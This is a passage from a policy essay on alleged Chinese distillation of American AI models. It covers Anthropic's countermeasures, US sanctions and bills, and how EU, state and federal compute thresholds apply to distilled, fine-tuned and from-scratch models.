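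The newest allegation has the weakest evidence. In October, The Information cited unnamed people with direct knowledge in reporting that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody had published logs, account records or training data supporting the claim, and that none of the three companies had confirmed it.

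### The Chinese replies

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The denial came before the September allegations and does not rule out that some of K3's training data came from Claude.

China's Commerce Ministry has rejected the American government's accusations as baseless in fact and in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The legal objection has some force. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist says that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic do restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models, but only in their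 terms of service, which are private contracts.

Chinese officials took a softer line in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official quoted in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report from November.

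For that report, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In 2026 another group used GPT-4o to generate plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

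These papers openly name their teacher models, and the data sets Reuters describes are small. The papers support the Chinese claim that distillation is ordinary practice, but they neither confirm nor refute the alleged secret collection of 151 million exchanges. Reuters also found that Beijing encourages companies to use distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but it found no government document telling them to distil American models.

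The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### How much the outputs help

The volumes vary widely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would have a negligible effect on its next large model, and that Moonshot and MiniMax had made much broader use of Claude. DeepSeek's exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used to train R1's students. Alibaba's 151 million is almost 190 times those 800,000 examples.

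If each of Alibaba's exchanges yielded 5,000 tokens of useful text, the total would be

151 million × 5,000 ≈ 755 billion tokens

That is probably too high, because in programming work one exchange is often a single short step. At 500 tokens per exchange, the total would still be 75 billion, or 19 times what Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1, so Alibaba took more than enough for post-training. But even 755 billion tokens is only 5% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, which is far too little to replace pre-training.

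The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. This is the best-known estimate of distillation's overall effect, but the newspaper does not explain how Khan reached it, so it carries no more weight than an informed opinion.

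The growth rate assumed in the previous section allows at least a plausibility check. If the leaders' effective compute grows 25-fold a year, an extra lag of three months corresponds to a factor of 25^0.25 ≈ 2.2 in compute, and six months to a factor of 5. This is consistent with Epoch AI's tentative view that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold.

However, Khan's estimate may be too high. By the figures from 80,000 Hours, the actual lag is half of what the gap in chips alone would predict. If distillation explains a doubling, it explains nearly all of that difference and leaves almost nothing for published methods, better data and good engineering to explain, which seems unlikely.

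SCSP concludes that scores alone cannot separate Chinese engineering from the effects of distillation. It reads Epoch AI's index as showing a gap between America and China of about 3 points in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 points that November. Kimi K3 later came within 5 points of Claude Fable 5. The gap was therefore smallest more than a year before the largest distillation campaigns Anthropic has reported. The agencies say distillation was already under way by late 2024, but nobody has published a count for that period.

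Some Chinese models write measurably like American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. This is at best suggestive of distillation, because a model can also pick up these habits from web pages. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models in V3's pre-training data. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". DeepSeek's disclosure supports that claim, but doesn't show how much of the gains came from distillation.

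ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers something closer to a comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. According to the Hindustan Times, he acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. He thought distillation would let a company keep closing the gap with the leader but would hardly let it overtake. His admission is evidence that closed models' outputs matter, though he also has a reason to blame slow progress on the strategy he had just chosen.

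### Anthropic's defences as a natural experiment

On 12 October Anthropic announced that new defences had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also expresses this as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. The company mainly protects Claude's reasoning traces, because distillers value them more than final answers. A classifier blocks requests that look like attempts to extract them, and Anthropic says it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

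These results come from Anthropic's own evaluations, and the company does not know how long the defences will hold, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out. Anthropic's counts exclude any extraction it fails to detect, so some of the fall could reflect better concealment. In July, Uren (2026) had predicted in the online journal Lawfare that America would not beat what he called the distillation ecosystem.

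The defences also cost Anthropic money. The company says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Hindustan Times puts the possible loss at 5 to 7% of revenue. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, which makes repeated attempts expensive but means that a few legitimate users pay for requests that go unanswered. The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. Legitimate users who came under suspicion would then get worse answers without knowing it.

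If the cut is as large as Anthropic claims, later Chinese models will test how much distillation matters. If Khan is right, models trained without Claude's reasoning should trail by several months more than their predecessors did. The effect should be clearest in programming and tool use, which the distillers targeted, and weak in factual recall, which depends more on pre-training. If the lag stays at six to eight months on tests that developers cannot easily train for, distillation from Claude was probably less important than US officials believe.

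Several things will blur the result:

- Developers still have the data they collected before the defences came in. If a new model takes about three months to train, the first fair comparisons will come from models released in 2027.
- A 99% cut may not be enough. One per cent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for R1's students.
- Distillers can turn to other teachers. The sources behind the October report on GPT-6 Astra said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI.
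- The measurements are coarse. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag shifts by two months depending on the rule it uses, so an effect of that size would be hard to see.

ByteDance could serve as a rough control group. If its rivals lose ground after the defences are introduced and ByteDance does not, reduced distillation becomes a more likely explanation than, say, a chip shortage that affects them all.

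### What distillation does to chip export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese AI development. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation makes these controls look less effective than they are. According to the post, observers see Chinese models improve quickly and conclude that engineering has made the chips unnecessary, when part of the progress came from American models. Anthropic added that distillation at scale itself requires advanced chips, which it believes strengthens the case for the controls.

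The first part of the argument is sound if the alleged volumes are roughly right. The second needs qualifying. The teacher writes its answers on the American company's chips, and the student's developer needs relatively few to train on them. One pass of a model like V3 through 755 billion tokens would take

6 × 37 billion × 755 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP

or about 140,000 hours on H800 chips, a twentieth of what V3's own training took. Chip controls barely limit this step.

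They limit the steps around distillation much more. The developer has to pre-train a base model good enough to learn from the traces, and there is far too little distilled text to do that. The student model usually also needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts to become reliable across many kinds of task. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because it got repeated use out of one expensive query. A distilled model can be smaller and so cheaper to run, but serving millions of users after release still takes many chips.

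American companies reportedly spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning, which gives a rough upper limit on how far distillation could reduce the compute a competitor needs. A competitor that could replace all of its reinforcement learning with training on another model's outputs would still need chips for everything else, so its total requirement would fall by perhaps half. Several Chinese researchers also doubt that distillation would help if AI systems began to build their own successors, because building them might depend on infrastructure that the companies doing the distilling lack.

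Access to outputs and access to chips are therefore partial substitutes, so tighter chip controls make distillation more attractive. Export law treats the two very differently. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to Alibaba by May 2026. None of the chips it had approved for Chinese buyers had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200, the main chip involved.

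### The American response

In a memorandum known as NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy designates foreign distillation campaigns a threat to national security. The office presents the policy as a defence of fair competition and of the wide spread of AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as an attempt to keep global access to advanced AI in line with American interests.

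The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which covers extraction from closed models. The bill would create a public list of offenders, require reports to Congress, and provide for sanctions and export controls.

Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but criticises its definition of the offence, which relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write these terms themselves, change them often and forbid many harmless things. Under this definition, the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on 5,000 answers from o1 might count as offenders. Maldonado would instead require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities.

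Maldonado also worries that the government would probably rely on what AI companies disclose, which nobody outside them may have checked, and that a wrongly listed organisation could do little about it. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each listing, and explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing. The Defense Department wants models free of usage restrictions, which may tempt it to train around the refusals of commercial models, so she also asks it to explain how its own practice would comply.

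On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened faster action, writing that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert distillation amounts to theft. American firms generally need a licence to sell controlled technology to a company on that list, so listed distillers would lose access to chips as a penalty for taking model outputs.

By the end of November, the government had acted mainly on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data-centre company that officials had investigated for suspected chip smuggling. Members of both parties wanted to attach tighter controls to the year-end defence bill, and the four proposals that Lau and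 colleagues name all concern chip exports. One would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, so any distillation bill that Congress does not pass before January will have to start again under a new majority.

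## What existing and proposed laws count

Congress had not passed a law against distillation by the end of November 2026. But other laws already cover the developers of powerful models, and most of them use training compute to decide which models they apply to. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, use 10²⁶. By Epoch AI's estimates, the models compared earlier fall on different sides of these lines:

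| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

GPT-5 is below the American threshold if the speculative figure for its training compute is roughly right. Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of GPT-5, is below both the American and European thresholds. Whether Kimi K3 exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on how much text Moonshot trained it on. At 6.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, its pre-training would pass that threshold after about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3.

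### The European Union's two thresholds

The AI Act puts duties on providers, meaning companies that develop a model (or have one developed for them) and offer it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as offering it on the EU market.

The lower threshold comes from *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, rather than from the Act itself. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model under a genuinely free licence and don't charge for it are exempt from most of the documentation duties.

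The AI Office's April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), set this threshold at 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it to 10²³ after deciding that its examples below that level, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the law was meant for. Even the higher threshold includes some very small models. One example in the final guidelines has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The Qwen model from which Sina Weibo made VibeThinker-1.5B is about the same size.

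The Act sets the higher threshold, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as posing a systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Models released under free licences also lose the exemptions they have below this threshold.

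A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold. Because companies plan their compute in advance, they may know this before training begins. The provider may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and cannot use its own safety measures to justify an exemption. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore avoid the classification in a few years, even if the legal threshold stays the same.

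The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This power could cover a model that matches the leaders with far less training compute. But the Commission usually has to notice such a model and build a case, whereas the duties begin automatically for models above the threshold.

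The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025, such as the original V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

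### What counts towards 10²⁵

The two European thresholds use different totals. For the 10²³ line, providers count only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ line, they count nearly everything that adds to the model's capabilities before release:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | yes |
| Generating training data that is not public, including data later thrown away | yes |
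| Generating training data that is public | no |
| Training another model whose parameters the new one reuses | yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | no |
| Training a critic or reward model | no |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | no |
| Tests of the finished model | no |

Like the Frontier Model Forum, the Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and leaves out computation repeated to save memory. Providers can choose how to estimate the total, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

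A mistake about mixtures of experts would matter much more. The guidelines give the formula 6 × P × D, with P as the total number of parameters, only for dense models. Applying it to V3 would put the model's training compute at six times the threshold instead of a third of it. The April draft had a footnote explaining that only active parameters count.

### Teachers and students under the EU rules

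The compute used to train a third party's teacher model does not count towards the student's total. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation" and make no distinction based on who owns the parent.

A developer who quantises a model, which means storing its parameters in a less precise number format, must include the compute behind the original because the new model reuses its parameters. This does not apply to a distilled model, or student, that learns only from the teacher's text. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a legal summary from the law firm DLA Piper's Technology's Legal Edge, is therefore wrong about such students when it says that developers of distilled and quantised models must include the original's compute.

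The compute used to generate a teacher model's text counts if the text isn't public. For models trained on R1's output, that adds the 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP used to generate 4 billion tokens, but none of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train R1. A developer who trains on a public collection of R1 traces doesn't have to count the 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP either.

The rule would add little even for the distillation campaigns that Anthropic alleges. Suppose a company collected 755 billion tokens, the highest estimate above for Alibaba, from a closed teacher with 100 billion active parameters. That size is only a guess, and the student's developer would have to guess too. The total is

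2 × 100 billion × 755 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

or 1.5% of the threshold.

The law is less clear when a company distils its own model. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, with the same duties, and cites distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins. If a company shrinks its flagship and trains the smaller version on the flagship's outputs, the result may therefore be classified the same way as the flagship. A distilled model with its own pre-training run looks more like a separate model. The guidelines do not address either case specifically.

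The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and its reading fits the Act's preamble, which includes "synthetic data generation" in the count but does not mention training the model that generates the data.

### The one-third rule for modified models

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The Commission's rough test is

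C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

Sina Weibo's post-training of VibeThinker-1.5B used at most 3% as much compute as training its base model. If another company had turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1, it would have added about 5% to V3's training compute. Both figures are far below the one-third threshold.

Cursor's Composer 2.5 probably does, because Cursor seems to have used nearly six times the compute behind its base model, Kimi K2.5. If the base accounts for 15% of the total, Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 gives

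5.8 × 10²⁴ ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The compute used to train reused parameters counts, so Composer 2.5 would be well over the European systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, though still below 10²⁶. The compute estimate is rough, but it would have to be almost four times too high for the model to fall below the European threshold.

Some modifiers can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original model took. They use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is classified as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it is not. If a very large original took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a modifier that knows this can use 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the test makes it a provider. That is more than six times the threshold for a model trained from scratch, and twenty times the limit for a modifier that doesn't know.

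The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and says the rule is mainly for the future. It chose a relative test because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. But compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. Hu and colleagues' student model improved greatly with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train its base model. DLA Piper's lawyers have also seen small fine-tuning runs quickly change what a model can do, and they think a change could be legally significant well below one third. This is possible because the one-third test is only indicative. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission is more reassuring to developers and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases.

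Modifiers that do become providers have lighter duties than the original developer, because they need to document only their own changes and new data. But if the model was already classified as a systemic risk, the modifier takes on the full set of duties for such models.

### The European threshold in 2026

The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ figure without a new law, and can add other indicators such as test scores. According to its FAQ, it must adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

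LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months.

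The EU amended the AI Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main change postponed duties for high-risk systems, a separate category based on how people use an AI system. The amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). In September, the EU AI Act website's copy of *Article 51* still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold.

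If the Commission raised its compute threshold to the American level, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 would fall below it by Epoch AI's estimates. The Commission would then have to rely on designation to cover any model that matches them with less compute.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first of the current state laws on frontier models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A state agency must recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions. Illinois legislators have taken up the same subject in SB 315.

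New York originally chose a different definition, the only one among these rules to name distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of more than 100 million dollars
- a model made by distilling one of those, at a compute cost of more than 5 million dollars

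Distillation meant using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, regardless of who owned the larger model. The cost covered only the final training run, priced at average American cloud rates, so it excluded earlier experiments.

At the rental price and training speed DeepSeek reported, 5 million dollars pays for 2.5 million chip hours, or about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a student would have needed almost as much compute as V3 to qualify. R1's students would have cost about 1,300 dollars for one pass through the traces, which is far too little. They would also have failed to qualify because R1 was not a frontier model under the first definition.

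The clause also had limited reach because the duties applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A developer that trained only student models, at $6 million each, could have trained sixteen without reaching that total. The clause would mainly have covered smaller versions of large companies' own models. Universities were exempt when doing academic research.

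The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), introduced in January as bill S8828, repeals the 2025 article and adopts California's definition almost word for word. Its definitions do not mention distillation, so the distillation clause did not survive, though law-firm summaries disagree on this point. New York has since finalised the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

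In the new version, every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2028, a state office will report annually on any changes to the law it recommends.

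Neither state counts a teacher model's training compute. A student model learns from the teacher's answers but is not a modified version of the teacher, so the clause on modifications doesn't add the teacher's training compute to the total. Unlike the EU guidelines, the New York bill also has no rules for synthetic data, so developers have to decide for themselves whether generating it is part of a training run.

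### Federal rules and bills

The 10²⁶ figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models above that threshold and about their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1.

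The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would create a new federal regime. It again uses 10²⁶, and it counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heavier duties depend on two money tests, and a developer must meet both over a three-year period:

| Category | Revenue | Spending on AI development |
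|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | over 50 million dollars | at least 1 billion dollars |
| Very large frontier developer | over 5 billion dollars | at least 10 billion dollars |

Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. A licensed outside organisation would also judge whether very large developers' plans and other precautions are adequate.

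The spending test covers development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so it includes the cost of failed experiments and trial runs, which a FLOP count leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's research compute cost 5 billion dollars in 2024, five times the test's lower limit of 1 billion over three years. If DeepSeek spent about 56 million dollars on V3, including experiments, it would need eighteen such projects in three years to reach that limit. The test only narrows the bill's reach, so a company that spends billions but never trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is not covered.

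The bill allows the responsible official at the Commerce Department to "increase" the compute and money thresholds, and requires a review at least every two years. It gives no power to lower them. Yet the official is supposed to choose the level that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking into account improvements in algorithms and hardware. These instructions could conflict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. An official who concluded that the threshold should fall would have to ask Congress to change the law. (Whether it should fall is a separate dispute, for the next section.)

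Like the distillation bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its threshold at $100 million of compute. At DeepSeek's rental price and speed, one dollar buys about 5.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $100 million buys 5.9 × 10²⁵, somewhat less than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, $100 million will buy 10²⁶ FLOP after about a year and a half. Unless legislators lower it, a dollar threshold therefore rises in FLOP as compute gets cheaper.

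### Four cases under each rule

The table applies these rules to four models:

- **From scratch:** a model the size of V3, trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 5.6 million dollars.
- **Student:** a 32-billion-parameter model that learns from 4 billion tokens written by another company's 10²⁶ FLOP model. Its base took 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- **Reinforcement learning:** R1's post-training, at most 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, if another company had applied it to V3's open base model.
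- **Large run:** a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about 340 million dollars at DeepSeek's rent and speed.

| Rule | From scratch | Student | Reinforcement learning | Large run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | basic duties, unless designated | basic duties if the developer trained the base, otherwise usually none | usually none | systemic-risk duties |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | none | none | none | reporting |
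| California SB 53 and New York's current text | none | none | none | covered, with full duties above 500 million dollars in revenue |
| New York's 2025 text (replaced) | none | none, because it cost less than 5 million dollars | none | covered |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | none | none | none | covered, with heavier duties if the developer meets both money tests |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | below the limit | below the limit | below the limit | above the limit |

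Under New York's 2025 text, the student model falls outside the definition of a frontier model if its compute cost includes only fine-tuning. If the developer had also pre-trained the base model, the compute cost would have been about $5.9 million and the student would have met the definition. The developer would still have had no duties unless it had spent $100 million on frontier models.

The American rules in force do not distinguish between the first three cases. Even if they counted all the compute the student's developer used, including pre-training the base model, the total would be about 1/29 of the threshold. The rules would cover the student only if they counted the compute used to train the teacher, which no current rule does.

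The reinforcement learning case would change if training the open base model had taken more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, a company that fine-tuned the model with little compute would still fall far short of the one-third test, and the original provider would keep its duties. In New York, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, which seems to mean the developer's own compute. The FRONTIER Act omits those words. It covers anyone who has trained a frontier model with enough compute, and it counts the original training run in the total. On one reading, a university group that fine-tuned such a model for a few hundred dollars would become a frontier developer, though the revenue and spending tests would exempt it from the heavier duties.

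## Do compute thresholds still do their job?

No American rule in force covers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, or one distilled from a much larger model. Whether that is a fault depends on what the rule is for. A compute threshold can give a government early warning of the most capable new models, or put every model with a given ability under the same duties. In some proposed treaties, it would stop anyone from building such models. Reproducing a model's abilities with far less compute does little harm to early warning, but it makes applying the same duties to equally capable models nearly impossible, and it means prevention would work only for a limited time.

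### Early warning of the most capable models

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues in detail for using compute as an inexpensive initial filter to pick out the few models worth examining closely. Regulators in other fields also use initial filters. The American Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU imposes extra duties on very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users.

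Training compute is a practical measure for this purpose. A developer can calculate it before training begins from the model's design and the amount of data. Runs near the thresholds need thousands of chips and careful planning, so nobody exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP by accident. The measure is also hard to cheat. A developer could make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable, but with a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. A company that rents out chips can confirm how many hours a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Nobody requires that check yet, and existing rules rely on developers' own figures, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

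Compute is a much poorer measure of danger itself. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Because each of these relationships is imprecise, Heim and Koessler would use compute only to trigger notification, testing and temporary precautions. The safeguards a developer has to keep would then depend on the test results. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* and want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it. They add that courts could use a model's training compute even where no threshold applies, for instance to judge whether the developer should have foreseen a harm.

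A filter of this kind can still work when developers match a model's results with less compute, as long as the lower-compute model comes second. Epoch AI expects new abilities to keep appearing first among the developers that spend the most on compute. By its estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 were both above the European threshold, so a regulator could have examined them months before the updated R1 and Kimi K2.5 reached similar scores with less compute.

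The American threshold of 10²⁶ would have done worse. By the same estimates, it would have missed both o1 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5 outscored Grok 4, which was above the threshold. These estimates are speculative, but they suggest that the largest final training run doesn't reliably produce the best model. A developer's total research spending may be a better indicator, since OpenAI's total is several times what it spends on final training runs.

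### What a compute total leaves out

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a 2024 critique of compute thresholds by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. She argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore the gains developers make after training. She also warns that any fixed threshold might soon be obsolete.

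Heim and Koessler reply that her paper pays too little attention to a threshold's purpose. As a filter, it only has to select which models to examine, and later tests can clear the harmless ones. This addresses false alarms well but does not address missed models, because a model below the threshold never reaches those tests.

A threshold misses more models when more of their ability comes from compute that the law undercounts or ignores. Epoch AI describes three sources of such ability in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and the total was a fair guide to what a model could do.

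Reinforcement learning is the clearest exception. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond's science questions and 50% on the hardest MATH problems. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's additional training used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using that compute for more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing. On the slope that Mertens and colleagues measured for MMLU-Pro, another test of knowledge, 10% more compute would raise a score of 48% by less than one percentage point. Part of o1's gain comes from writing longer answers, but the model needed the additional training to use them well.

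The laws count pre-training and post-training compute equally. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave post-training out, because in 2024 fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a language model's compute. That advice is out of date, since Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's compute to its own additional training. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the upper end, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without those improvements. This matters less for early warning than it seems to, because the leading developers use the same techniques on larger base models and so usually stay ahead.

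The second source is compute used outside the main training run, such as for teacher models, synthetic data, and reward models, which are separate networks that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. OpenAI's researchers largely credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU's total leaves out the compute for teacher and reward models.

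Finally, people use models inside other software. Claude can do much more programming work in Claude Code, which gives it access to files and tools, than in a plain chat window, although its training compute is the same.

Epoch AI doubts that adjusting the threshold from time to time is enough now, because nobody knows how to weigh the different kinds of compute against each other or how they interact. Governments could rely on such adjustments if better pre-training were the only change. Epoch AI still considers a compute total useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

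### Compute spent on answering

A reasoning model usually does better when it writes more before answering. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this could undermine training thresholds in two ways. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) examines both using published test results. Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but it does not necessarily represent the institute's position.

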